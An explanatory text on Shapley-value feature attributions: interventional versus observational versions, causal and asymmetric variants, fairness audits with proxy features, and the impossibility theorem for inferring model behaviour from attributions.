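The amount by which a neuron is changed can determine whether another part of the model appears to help or hinder the correct answer. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false signal. They changed these neurons by varying doses and measured how much other parts of the model helped or hindered the correct answer. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions of 68 out of 81 candidates changed roughly linearly. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B worked against the correct answer by 2.1 units in the intact model but supported it by 3.9 at −7, the far end of the tested range. Two researchers who ablated the same neurons with different substitutes could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree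 about whether the Gemma neuron helps or hinders the correct answer.

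## Interventional and observational Shapley values: two questions about one decision

A lender that averages over past applicants doesn't have to pick one baseline, but it still has to choose which applicants to average over. Suppose the lender treats an applicant's debt as known and income as unknown. It can fill in incomes from all past applicants, or only from those with the same debt. If people with high debts tend to earn less, the two procedures give different estimates and different attributions.

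Let $X$ be a random member of the reference distribution. The interventional Shapley value, which averages over baselines as in the previous section, is the Shapley value of

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

and the observational Shapley value is the Shapley value of

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small table of data. In the loan example, each row would be a past applicant. To find the output when only debt is known, the interventional version keeps every row and overwrites the debt column with the current applicant's debt. The observational version deletes the rows with a different debt. Both versions then average the model's output over the remaining rows.

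If the features are independent, applicants with the same debt have the same spread of incomes as everyone else, so deleting the other rows changes nothing on average. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that the two versions then give the same attributions for every model, but features in real data are rarely independent.

Lundberg and Lee allowed the features to be treated as independent, a simplification that turns SHAP's observational value function into the interventional one. In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available packages and found that almost all of them compute only interventional values. Someone who runs the usual software therefore normally gets these values rather than the observational ones that Lundberg and Lee defined.

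### Two coins that always match

Janzing and colleagues compare the two versions on a model with two features. Each feature is a fair coin flip, coded 1 or 0, and the two always match. The model outputs the first coin, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 between the two features.

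| Known coins | Average output, interventional | Average output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the second coin is known and the first is not. The interventional version sets the second coin to 1 and draws the first as usual, so the average output stays at 1/2. The observational version keeps only the cases where the second coin shows 1. The first coin also shows 1 in all those cases, so the average output is 1.

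The coins can be added in two orders. In the interventional version, the first coin adds 1/2 in both orders and the second adds nothing, so the attribution is (1/2, 0). In the observational version, whichever coin comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the attribution is (1/4, 1/4).

Both attributions are correct. The interventional values measure how much the output depends on what someone enters for each coin, while the observational values measure how much an observer learns about the output from seeing each coin. An observer who sees either coin can predict the output perfectly, so the observational values for the two coins are equal.

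The second coin gets 1/4 even though the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi had already described this failure of the dummy axiom. In one example, their model outputs $y^2$ and ignores $x$. Nearly everyone in the population has $x = 1$ and either $y = 1$ or $y = 2$, but one very rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. For that case the output is 25 and the average is about 2.5. Since $x = 5$ occurs only together with $y = 5$, either value identifies the case, and each feature gets half the difference, or 11.25. They also found that the observational version gave credit to all ten features in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three.

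Shapley's axioms apply to the value function $v$, not to the model. The observational $v$ depends on both the model and the data, so a feature can change it through the data alone. The second coin does this when it is added first, raising $v$ from 0 to 1/2. A feature that the model ignores never changes the interventional $v$, so in that version the dummy axiom also holds for the model.

Another example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how observational values can confuse someone who reads them as a description of the model. The model is $f = 100x + y$, and the population consists of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. The observational value of $y$ is about +16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for the input (1, 1), even though raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 reveals that the output is high.

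Observational values also depend on which features the explainer lists. Sundararajan and Najmi report that these values violate linearity. In the $y^2$ example, $y$ gets 22.5 when it is the only feature listed. For a model that outputs $x$, with only $x$ listed, $y$ gets nothing. Linearity would therefore give $y$ 22.5 for the sum of the two models, but with both features listed it gets 13.25. The violation disappears when both features are always listed, because $y$ then gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second.

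Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this dependence in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell.

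### Setting a value and observing it

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. The real characteristics may influence each other in complicated ways, but the entered numbers are the causes of the output, because the model computes it from them alone.

To learn how the output depends on the debt figure, one would therefore set that figure and leave the other figures alone. Causal theory distinguishes this from observing a debt that is already there. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, setting the features in $S$ is written $do(X_S = x_S)$. When we observe a high debt, a low income becomes more likely, so the average output changes partly because of income. When we enter a high debt, the income figures stay the same. The average output after setting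 the features is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr],$$

which, apart from the constant, is the interventional value function. The argument requires no knowledge of how income and debt influence each other in the world, since it concerns only what happens inside the computer.

Rozenfeld turns the same reasoning against the observational version. Take a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The observational value of the first feature is

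$$\phi_1 = \beta_1\Bigl(x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2\Bigr) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_2 x_1.$$

The interventional value is $\beta_1 x_1$. If the model does not use the first feature, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the observational value is still $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that with two features, the observational value is the average of two causal analyses, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the reverse holds. He concludes that using the observational version means treating correlation as causation, and that nobody should use it when features are correlated.

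This conclusion follows only if the values are supposed to describe causes. Jullum and colleagues instead read them as a measure of how valuable it is to observe each feature, and association is the right thing to measure for that purpose. An experiment by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), reported in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, supports this reading. The task was to predict whether someone had ever taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the observational values of a single model trained on all ten features. Observational values can therefore show which features carry information about an outcome, if the model predicts it well.

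Other experiments are less decisive than they look, because each side scored the methods against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which is the interventional value, as the true attribution. As expected, the interventional version had the smaller errors.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, did the reverse. They simulated data with three and ten features, took the observational values as the truth, and compared the standard SHAP software with several methods of estimating those values. In a test with ten features and skewed data, the average error was 1.182 for the standard software and 0.199 for their best method. But the standard software estimates interventional values, so much of its "error" is the difference between the two definitions. The experiment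 shows that their method estimates observational values well, but it gives no reason to prefer observational values.

### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to the interventional version is that overwriting one column and leaving the rest unchanged can produce people who cannot exist. Rozenfeld gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, found that census data can yield a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose household role is "husband". The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, yet these outputs count towards the attribution like any others.

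In a 2020 paper, Frye and colleagues measured how often each kind of explanation was wrong in a setting where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made the points outliers. They trained a model that separated outliers from normal points without error, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest attributions. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two thirds were wrong with the most noise they tried. The observational explanations were wrong far less often.

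The errors arise because the interventional version mixes features from different points. This breaks the pattern that makes a point normal, so the method creates new outliers in the course of explaining an old one. An outlier detector is an extreme case because its whole task is to detect unusual combinations of features. A model that adds up its features would not have this problem, since changing one feature changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are.

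Aas and colleagues found that the choice of version can reverse an explanation. They trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as the average balance and the number of transactions, and sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the observational version attributed the largest increase in default risk to one group, while the standard software attributed the largest decrease to the same group. Aas and colleagues trust the observational answer more because of their simulations, which used observational values as the benchmark. The disagreement can therefore be large in practice, but this example doesn't establish which version is right.

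Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version by arguing that an explanation of an algorithm should describe how the algorithm responds to its inputs, wherever they come from. Rozenfeld adds that unrealistic inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, which better engineering can at least partly fix.

However, interventional attributions have a difficulty that better engineering does not remove. Frye and colleagues point out that when features constrain each other, many different formulas produce the same output for every case that can occur. In the coin example, $-9x_1 + 10x_2$ equals $x_1$ whenever the coins match. The interventional attribution for the input (1, 1) is (1/2, 0) for the simple formula and (−4.5, 5) for the complicated one. The observational attribution is (1/4, 1/4) for both. The interventional attributions correctly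 reflect the difference between the formulas, but no real case would reveal that difference, and a provider could choose whichever formula gives the explanation it prefers.

The observational version avoids impossible inputs but is harder to estimate. It requires the distribution of the unknown features among people who share the known ones, and the data may contain no such people. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input with a unique value for every feature. Whichever feature becomes known first then identifies that input and gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal attribution, whatever the model does. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of random noise is enough to cause this.

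The usual remedy is to count people with similar values as matches, but someone has to decide how similar they must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different attributions. Aas and colleagues tested several statistical models of the population and found that the best one depended on the data. In a 2020 paper, Frye and colleagues trained neural networks for this purpose. An auditor who receives observational values therefore has to check a model of the population as well as the model that made the decision.

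### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data", and test each on a task it seems suited to.

The first task was to help people whom a lender might refuse. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a US company that arranged loans between individuals, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by either interventional or observational Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the population average. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

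The model's form almost guarantees this result, because in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional value. The interventional ranking therefore puts the most effective changes first. Chen and colleagues explain the finding in much the same way. Under the observational ranking, some of the ten changes go to features that are merely correlated with the important ones, and altering those does little. The test confirms that interventional values describe the model's response to altered inputs, but it doesn't show whether an applicant could alter one input without altering others.

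For the other task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding noise to the sum of those genes' activity. They then trained a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to use few features, and ranked the genes by importance under each version of Shapley values. At every point in the ranking, the observational list included more of the 40 genes than the interventional list.

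The lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may keep the wrong one, and retraining can move the credit from one gene to another. Interventional values give the dropped genes no credit. Observational values spread the credit over the group, so a researcher looking for genes to test in the laboratory is less likely to miss the one that matters. But they also credit genes that are only correlated with it, so a high rank can suggest a gene to test but doesn't show that the gene is a cause.

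Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and computed interventional values. This worked about as well as the lasso with observational values. It took seconds, whereas the preparation for the observational values took six hours on a laptop. When the aim is to learn about the data, it may therefore be better to train a suitable model than to change the explanation.

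Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values in most cases where the goal is to explain a model's decisions. This is a sensible default for audits too, because an audit usually concerns what a particular model did. However, some questions about protected characteristics are exceptions.

### A third question, about effects in the world

Neither version shows what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. Someone who gets a better-paid job may also pay off debts, and both changes would raise the lender's estimate. Interventional values leave out the change in debt, while observational values include the association between income and debt, whether or not one affects the other.

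Heskes and colleagues (2020) propose a value function for this question in *Causal Shapley Values*. Like Janzing and colleagues, they use $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, but they apply the $do$ to the person's real characteristics rather than to the numbers entered into the model. Setting a characteristic then also changes whatever it influences. This lets them split each attribution into a direct effect on the output, which is the only kind of effect that interventional values contain, and an indirect effect through other features.

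Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the observational value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If age influences education, age always comes first and gets credit for everything it reveals about the output, including through what it reveals about education. Education gets credit only for what it adds. This method gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps completeness, linearity and dummy. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is a poor requirement when one feature fully determines another, since a user may reasonably want to credit only the cause.

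The coins show how much depends on the causal story. The model is still $f = x_1$ and the input is still (1, 1).

| Why the coins match | Causal values | Asymmetric values |
|---|---|---|
| The first coin determines the second | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| The second coin determines the first | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |
| Something else determines both | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

The model, the input and the data are the same in every row, so an auditor cannot use them to determine which row applies. The last row also shows a weakness that Heskes and colleagues criticize. When a common cause makes the coins match, changing the second coin would not affect the first, yet the asymmetric values still give the second coin credit. Without a known order between the coins, the asymmetric values reduce to ordinary observational values.

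Heskes and colleagues illustrate the methods with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for the first day and 6,200 for the second. Interventional values were nearly the same for both predictions, which they attributed mostly to temperature. Asymmetric values attributed the predictions mostly to the season, because the season influences the temperature. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, and differed between the two days. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural and cite psychological research on how people assign causes, but they say user studies still have to confirm this.

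Asymmetric and causal Shapley values require different amounts of causal knowledge. Asymmetric values need a partial order, which can be as little as one feature known to precede another. Causal values also need a partial order, and for correlated features with no order between them, the analyst must specify whether the correlation comes from a common cause or mutual influence. Both methods also require estimating how features vary together, which is as hard as it is for observational values.

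Asymmetric values are sensitive to errors in the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coins shows 1. When the output is 1, each coin gets 1/4. If someone adds a causal link of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second, while the causal values stay the same.

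### Direct use of a protected characteristic

Suppose a town has two equally large ethnic groups, A and B, and two postcodes. Ninety percent of group A live in one postcode, and 90 percent of group B live in the other. The lender's model does not use ethnicity. It gives everyone in A's postcode an estimate of 60 and everyone in B's postcode an estimate of 40, so the average is 50. An auditor adds ethnicity to the list of features and requests the attribution for a member of group B who lives in B's postcode.

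| What the model uses | Version | Ethnicity | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | Interventional | 0 | −10 |
| Postcode only | Observational | −4 | −6 |
| Ethnicity only | Interventional | −10 | 0 |
| Ethnicity only | Observational | −6 | −4 |

The interventional version detects direct use. It gives ethnicity a nonzero value only if changing the ethnicity entry alone changes the output. It does not show that postcode can partly substitute for ethnicity. The observational version reflects the association between the two, but it does so for both models, and the −4 would be the same whether the lender chose postcode as a substitute for ethnicity or for some unrelated reason. If the two groups shared no postcodes, both models would get −5 and −5, so the observational values could not be used to distinguish them.

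Observational values can also mislead about an individual. A member of group B who lives in A's postcode gets an estimate of 60, like all their neighbors. The observational values are still −4 for ethnicity and +14 for postcode. Someone who read these values as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that it had lowered the applicant's estimate because of their ethnicity. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor checking for fairness may make this mistake and believe that a model is sensitive to a feature it never uses.

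It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and take an interventional value of zero as evidence that a model gives equal results across groups. In their 2020 paper, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new model agreed with the old one on more than 98.5 percent of the data and was just as accurate. Its interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while its observational values resembled those of the original. Frye and colleagues conclude that the two models have the same gender bias and that the interventional values hide it. It would be more precise to say that the interventional value correctly showed that the new model no longer used sex directly, but did not measure whether its results were equal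 for men and women.

Chen and colleagues see a use for observational values here, because they can attribute part of a decision to a sensitive feature that the developer left out of the model. They add that simpler methods, such as checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature, can also find proxies for it. Such a check is often easier to interpret, since it doesn't mix the correlation with the weight the model gives each input.

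Shapley values can also incorporate causal knowledge. In the postcode example, if ethnicity influences where people live, the causal value for ethnicity is −4, all of it an indirect effect, and the asymmetric value is −8. If a common cause explains the pattern instead, the causal value is 0. The auditor has to defend one of these explanations with evidence from outside the model.

In the census experiment in their 2019 paper, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of all the features, and accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. The assumed order caused this change by shifting credit to sex for whatever it reveals about the later features.

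The paper also discusses a standard under which a sensitive attribute may affect the output only through features that people accept as legitimate. Choosing those features requires a legal or moral judgment that no value function provides.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes testing for unequal treatment by training a second model to predict each person's group from the Shapley values of their decision. If it predicts better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently, even if both groups get favorable decisions equally often. This test can detect a model that penalizes a group through one feature and compensates it through another.

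But the standard is very strict. In a linear model, interventional values are just the features, shifted and rescaled, so the second model can succeed whenever the groups differ in any feature that the first model uses. The test would flag a lender that relied only on income if the groups had different incomes. This is reasonable for a screening test, but the auditor still has to decide whether the lender may use income.

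Each of the methods introduced so far answers its own question and invites its own misreading.

| Method | Question it answers | What it assumes | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | How do the differences from one comparison input share the change in output? | The baseline fits the question, and mixtures of the two inputs make sense | A zero means that the model ignores the feature |
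| Integrated Gradients | How do they share it when all features change gradually and together? | The baseline fits the question, and the values in between make sense | The axioms justify the baseline |
| Interventional Shapley value | How does the output depend on the value entered for each feature, compared with a population? | The model behaves sensibly on combinations that may never occur | A zero for ethnicity means that ethnic groups get equal results |
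| Observational Shapley value | How much does each feature tell an observer about the output? | Good estimates of how the features vary together, and a suitable list of features | A nonzero value means that the model uses the feature |
| Causal Shapley value | How would setting each feature in the world change the output, directly and through other features? | A partial causal order, and an explanation for the remaining correlations | The data alone established the effects |
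| Asymmetric Shapley value | What does each feature add to what its known causes already reveal? | A correct partial causal order, and no hidden common causes if the values are to describe effects | A large value for a root cause means that the model uses it directly |

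## What an attribution cannot tell about a model's behaviour

Several of the misreadings in this table come from using a number that compares an applicant with a baseline or a population to predict what the model would do if one feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many kinds of model, such predictions may be no better than guesses.

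### Testing a guess about the model

Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise the lender's estimate. The applicant has the attribution but cannot run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the estimate rises with income in a range around $30,000, and the alternative is that it falls. A test is any rule $h$ that takes the attribution and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

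The specificity of a test is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. The applicant doesn't know which model the lender uses, so both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis:

$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

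Here $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that satisfy the null hypothesis, $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains those that satisfy the alternative, and $\phi(f)$ is this applicant's attribution under the model $f$. A perfect test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. A test that ignores the attribution and rejects with a fixed probability of 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For any such test, whatever the fixed probability, specificity and sensitivity add up to 1.

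The main theorem is that if an attribution method is complete and linear, every test based on it satisfies

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1.$$

No way of interpreting the attribution gives the applicant a better guarantee than guessing does. The theorem applies to any two hypotheses about how the output depends on the feature within the chosen range, not only to whether the output rises or falls.

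"Complete" has its usual meaning here. A method is "linear" if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of the features, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, it gives feature $j$ the same attribution as if $f_j$ were the whole model and $x_j$ its only input. This differs from Shapley's linearity axiom and is roughly that axiom combined with the dummy axiom and applied to the model.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, part of the reference distribution, or the baseline itself if there is only one, must lie outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine the behavior being asked about inside that range with piecewise linear behavior outside it. Large enough ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, satisfy the second assumption.

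### The proof with one feature

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The average $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ depends on the model's outputs for everyone in the population, including people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. Changing the model for those people changes the attribution but not the model's behavior near the applicant.

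Suppose half of past applicants earned $30,000 and the other half earned $50,000. Three lenders use models that depend only on income, and each model's output is linear between the values shown.

| Model | Estimate at $25,000 | At $30,000 | At $35,000 | At $50,000 | Average | Attribution at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
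| C | 35 | 40 | 45 | 20 | 30 | +10 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, although a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Models A and C respond to a small raise in the same way, but their attributions have opposite signs.

The attribution in this example is half of $40 - f(50{,}000)$, so we can get any attribution by choosing the estimate at $50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version as a separate theorem: for any behavior near $x$ and any number $\phi$, the class contains a model with that behavior and that attribution. The main theorem follows from comparing one model from each hypothesis, both with the same attribution. The test can't distinguish them, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $t$ for both. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - t$ and its sensitivity at most $t$, so their sum is at most 1.

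For models with several features, the proof uses a sum of one-feature functions. The linearity condition reduces each attribution to the one-feature case.

The construction can produce a smaller range of attributions when the model's output is bounded. An estimate in percent must stay between 0 and 100, so the attribution in the example can only range from −30 to +20. If hardly any past applicants earned $50,000, the range would be even narrower. The theorem allows any real number as an output, which suits log odds better than probabilities.

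The assumption about the reference distribution also suggests when an attribution does answer the applicant's question. If the baseline has an income of $31,000 and otherwise matches the applicant, the attribution to income is exactly the difference between the two estimates.

### What the theorem covers

The axioms do not contradict each other, although the paper's title might suggest that they do. Its appendix proves that SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough. The impossibility result concerns inferring the model's nearby behavior from the attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result about feature rankings when several equally good models are available.

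The appendix defines SHAP by the interventional value function. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for observational values, but say that it would need a different proof, because observational values violate their linearity condition when features depend on each other. In the example of the two matching coins, the condition requires the second coin's value to be zero, but its observational value is 1/4.

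Observational values are not necessarily safe to use for such questions either. The two versions agree when the features are independent or when there is only one feature, as in the income example, so the theorem then applies to both.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class, but a particular attribution may still correctly indicate how the model behaves. Someone who knows more about the model can do better than guess. If the model is linear, for example, dividing a feature's interventional value by the feature's deviation from its average gives the exact effect of a one-unit change, unless that deviation is zero.

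### Which way to change a feature, and whether it matters

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, which means finding out what a person could change to get a better outcome. In their simple version, the user asks whether the average output is higher just above a feature's current value or just below it. The second is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. The user asks whether the output stays constant as the feature varies within a range, or changes by at least some amount $\varepsilon$.

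For both tasks, no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. Raising a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with zero attribution. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had already shown that continuous attribution methods can fail at recourse near a model's decision boundary, but the newer theorem applies to any input that meets its assumptions.

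Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the second misreading. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and others interpreted Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because its proof is for continuous features and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a yes-or-no feature can also have a Shapley value of zero and still affect some outcomes, as an example below shows.

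The gradient is a better guide to the effect of very small changes. At $30,000, it is +1 point per thousand dollars under models A and C and −1 under model B, so it gives the right direction for all three. It does not satisfy completeness, use a baseline, or depend on the model's behaviour at $50,000.

The paper states that for a small enough range around $x$, a test based on the gradient has a specificity and sensitivity of 1. But in the proof, the range can depend on the model, while the statement requires one range for a whole class of models. A model can be flat at exactly $30,000 and steep a few dollars away, so no single range works for every differentiable model. The guarantee would hold for a class of models whose gradients can't change too quickly.

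An attribution can mislead even when the class of models is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the one-feature models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with a fixed power $n$ of at least 2 and a coefficient $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at $x = 1$ and compare the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope. They report that the signs differ with a probability between 25 and 50 percent if the average of $X^n$ in the population is between 1/2 and 1.

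For example, let $a = 1$ and $n = 2$, so that the output is $X^2 - X$, and suppose that $X$ averages 0 and $X^2$ averages 0.6. The output at $X = 1$ is 0 and the average output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6. But the slope at $X = 1$ is +1, so raising the feature from 1 raises the output.

The proof assumes that $X$ averages zero, although the paper's statement of the result omits this. Under that assumption, the attribution is positive only when $a$ is above $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n])$, which is more than 2, while the slope is positive whenever $a$ is above $1/n$, which is at most 1/2. The signs therefore differ whenever $a$ is between 1/2 and 2, which happens with a probability of 28.6 percent. If $X$ has a different average, the signs can be far less likely to differ. For example, the probability is only about 4 percent when $n = 2$, $X$ averages 0.75 and $X^2$ averages 0.6.

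### Experiments on trained networks

Networks trained on real data might behave more regularly than the models in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image data sets. The tables covered credit approval, wine origin, chess endings, protein location in bacteria and abalone age. The images showed handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The researchers trained ten networks on each data set from different random starting points and computed feature attributions for 20 test inputs per network.

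For each feature they tested, they made 20 copies of the input in which that feature varied by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They ran the network on these copies to get the correct answers. In the recourse task, they checked whether the average output was higher for the raised or the lowered values. In the spurious-feature task, they checked whether the output varied more than it did in 80 percent of comparable cases.

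They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions. For recourse, they predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above a threshold. For spurious features, they predicted a large effect if the absolute value of the attribution was above a threshold. They repeated each test with 40 thresholds and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good test produces a curve well above the diagonal line expected from guessing.

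SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of the experiments. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better, but in other cases did no better than guessing. These were the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. The paper suggests that this difference may be because networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the gradient to remain informative over a wider range.

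These results show that a common way of reading attributions is unreliable, but they probably understate how much information the attributions contain. Suppose a lender's estimate rises by 1 point per thousand dollars at every income, and the average income is $50,000. An applicant who earns $30,000 gets an attribution of −20, and one who earns $70,000 gets +20. With a threshold of zero, the recourse test would predict that the first applicant could raise the estimate by earning less and the second by earning more. It would be right only for the second, even though dividing each attribution by the applicant's income minus the average, in thousands of dollars, gives the correct slope for both.

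The same problem may explain why the choice of baseline mattered for Integrated Gradients. Rescaling set each feature's average to zero, and a baseline of all zeros generally did worse than a baseline of each feature's minimum. No feature value is below its minimum, so in a linear model the attribution against that baseline has the same sign as the slope. With the average as the baseline, the sign is reversed for every value below the average.

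The theorem covers every way of reading the attribution, including dividing it by the distance from the average, so it doesn't depend on this test. The test also reflects practice, since Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses the sign and size of SHAP values or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust for fairer outcomes.

### Running the model instead

They recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs instead. An applicant who wants to know whether $5,000 less debt would lead to approval needs one run of the model with the lower figure. In the experiments, 20 runs were enough to determine the correct answer for a feature. Each SHAP estimate on tabular data, by comparison, averaged over 100 reference inputs and 500 sets of features.

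Someone who can request attributions for altered inputs can recover much of the same information. In the one-feature example, subtracting the attribution at $30,000 from the attribution at $31,000 cancels the population average and leaves the change in the estimate. But anyone with that much access could normally request the estimates directly.

A finite number of runs can miss a narrow spike in the output, so a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Let $L$ be that limit, and suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to $\delta$ ever raises the output by at least $\varepsilon$. If it does so at some point, the output must also be higher than before at every point within $\varepsilon/L$ of it. Bilodeau and colleagues check $n$ random points in the range and report an effect if the output is higher at any of them. This test never gives a false alarm, so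 its specificity is 1. They give its sensitivity as

$$\text{Sens} = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

The formula slightly overstates how easily random points detect an effect. If the output peaks at the end of the range, half of the interval around the peak lies outside the range, so a random point is only half as likely to land in that interval. Evenly spaced points avoid this problem. With $L = 1$, changes of up to 5 percent, and an effect of at least 1 percent, three evenly spaced runs are certain to detect the effect of a single feature.

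Testing takes many more runs when features can act together. The paper considers ten pixels that might contain a watermark, with the same limits, and reports that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90 percent. Its formula for several features gives about 22,000. But if the effect peaks where all ten pixels reach their largest change, random checks would need about 22 million runs. A grid with three values per pixel takes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ runs and cannot miss the effect.

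Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models limited only by $L$, the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the number of features that change together, however the inputs are chosen. Direct querying therefore takes few runs for questions about one or two features, which include much of what a refused applicant wants to know, but many more when an auditor wants to rule out every combination.

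### Features that could not have changed the decision

A separate line of research uses logic to reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

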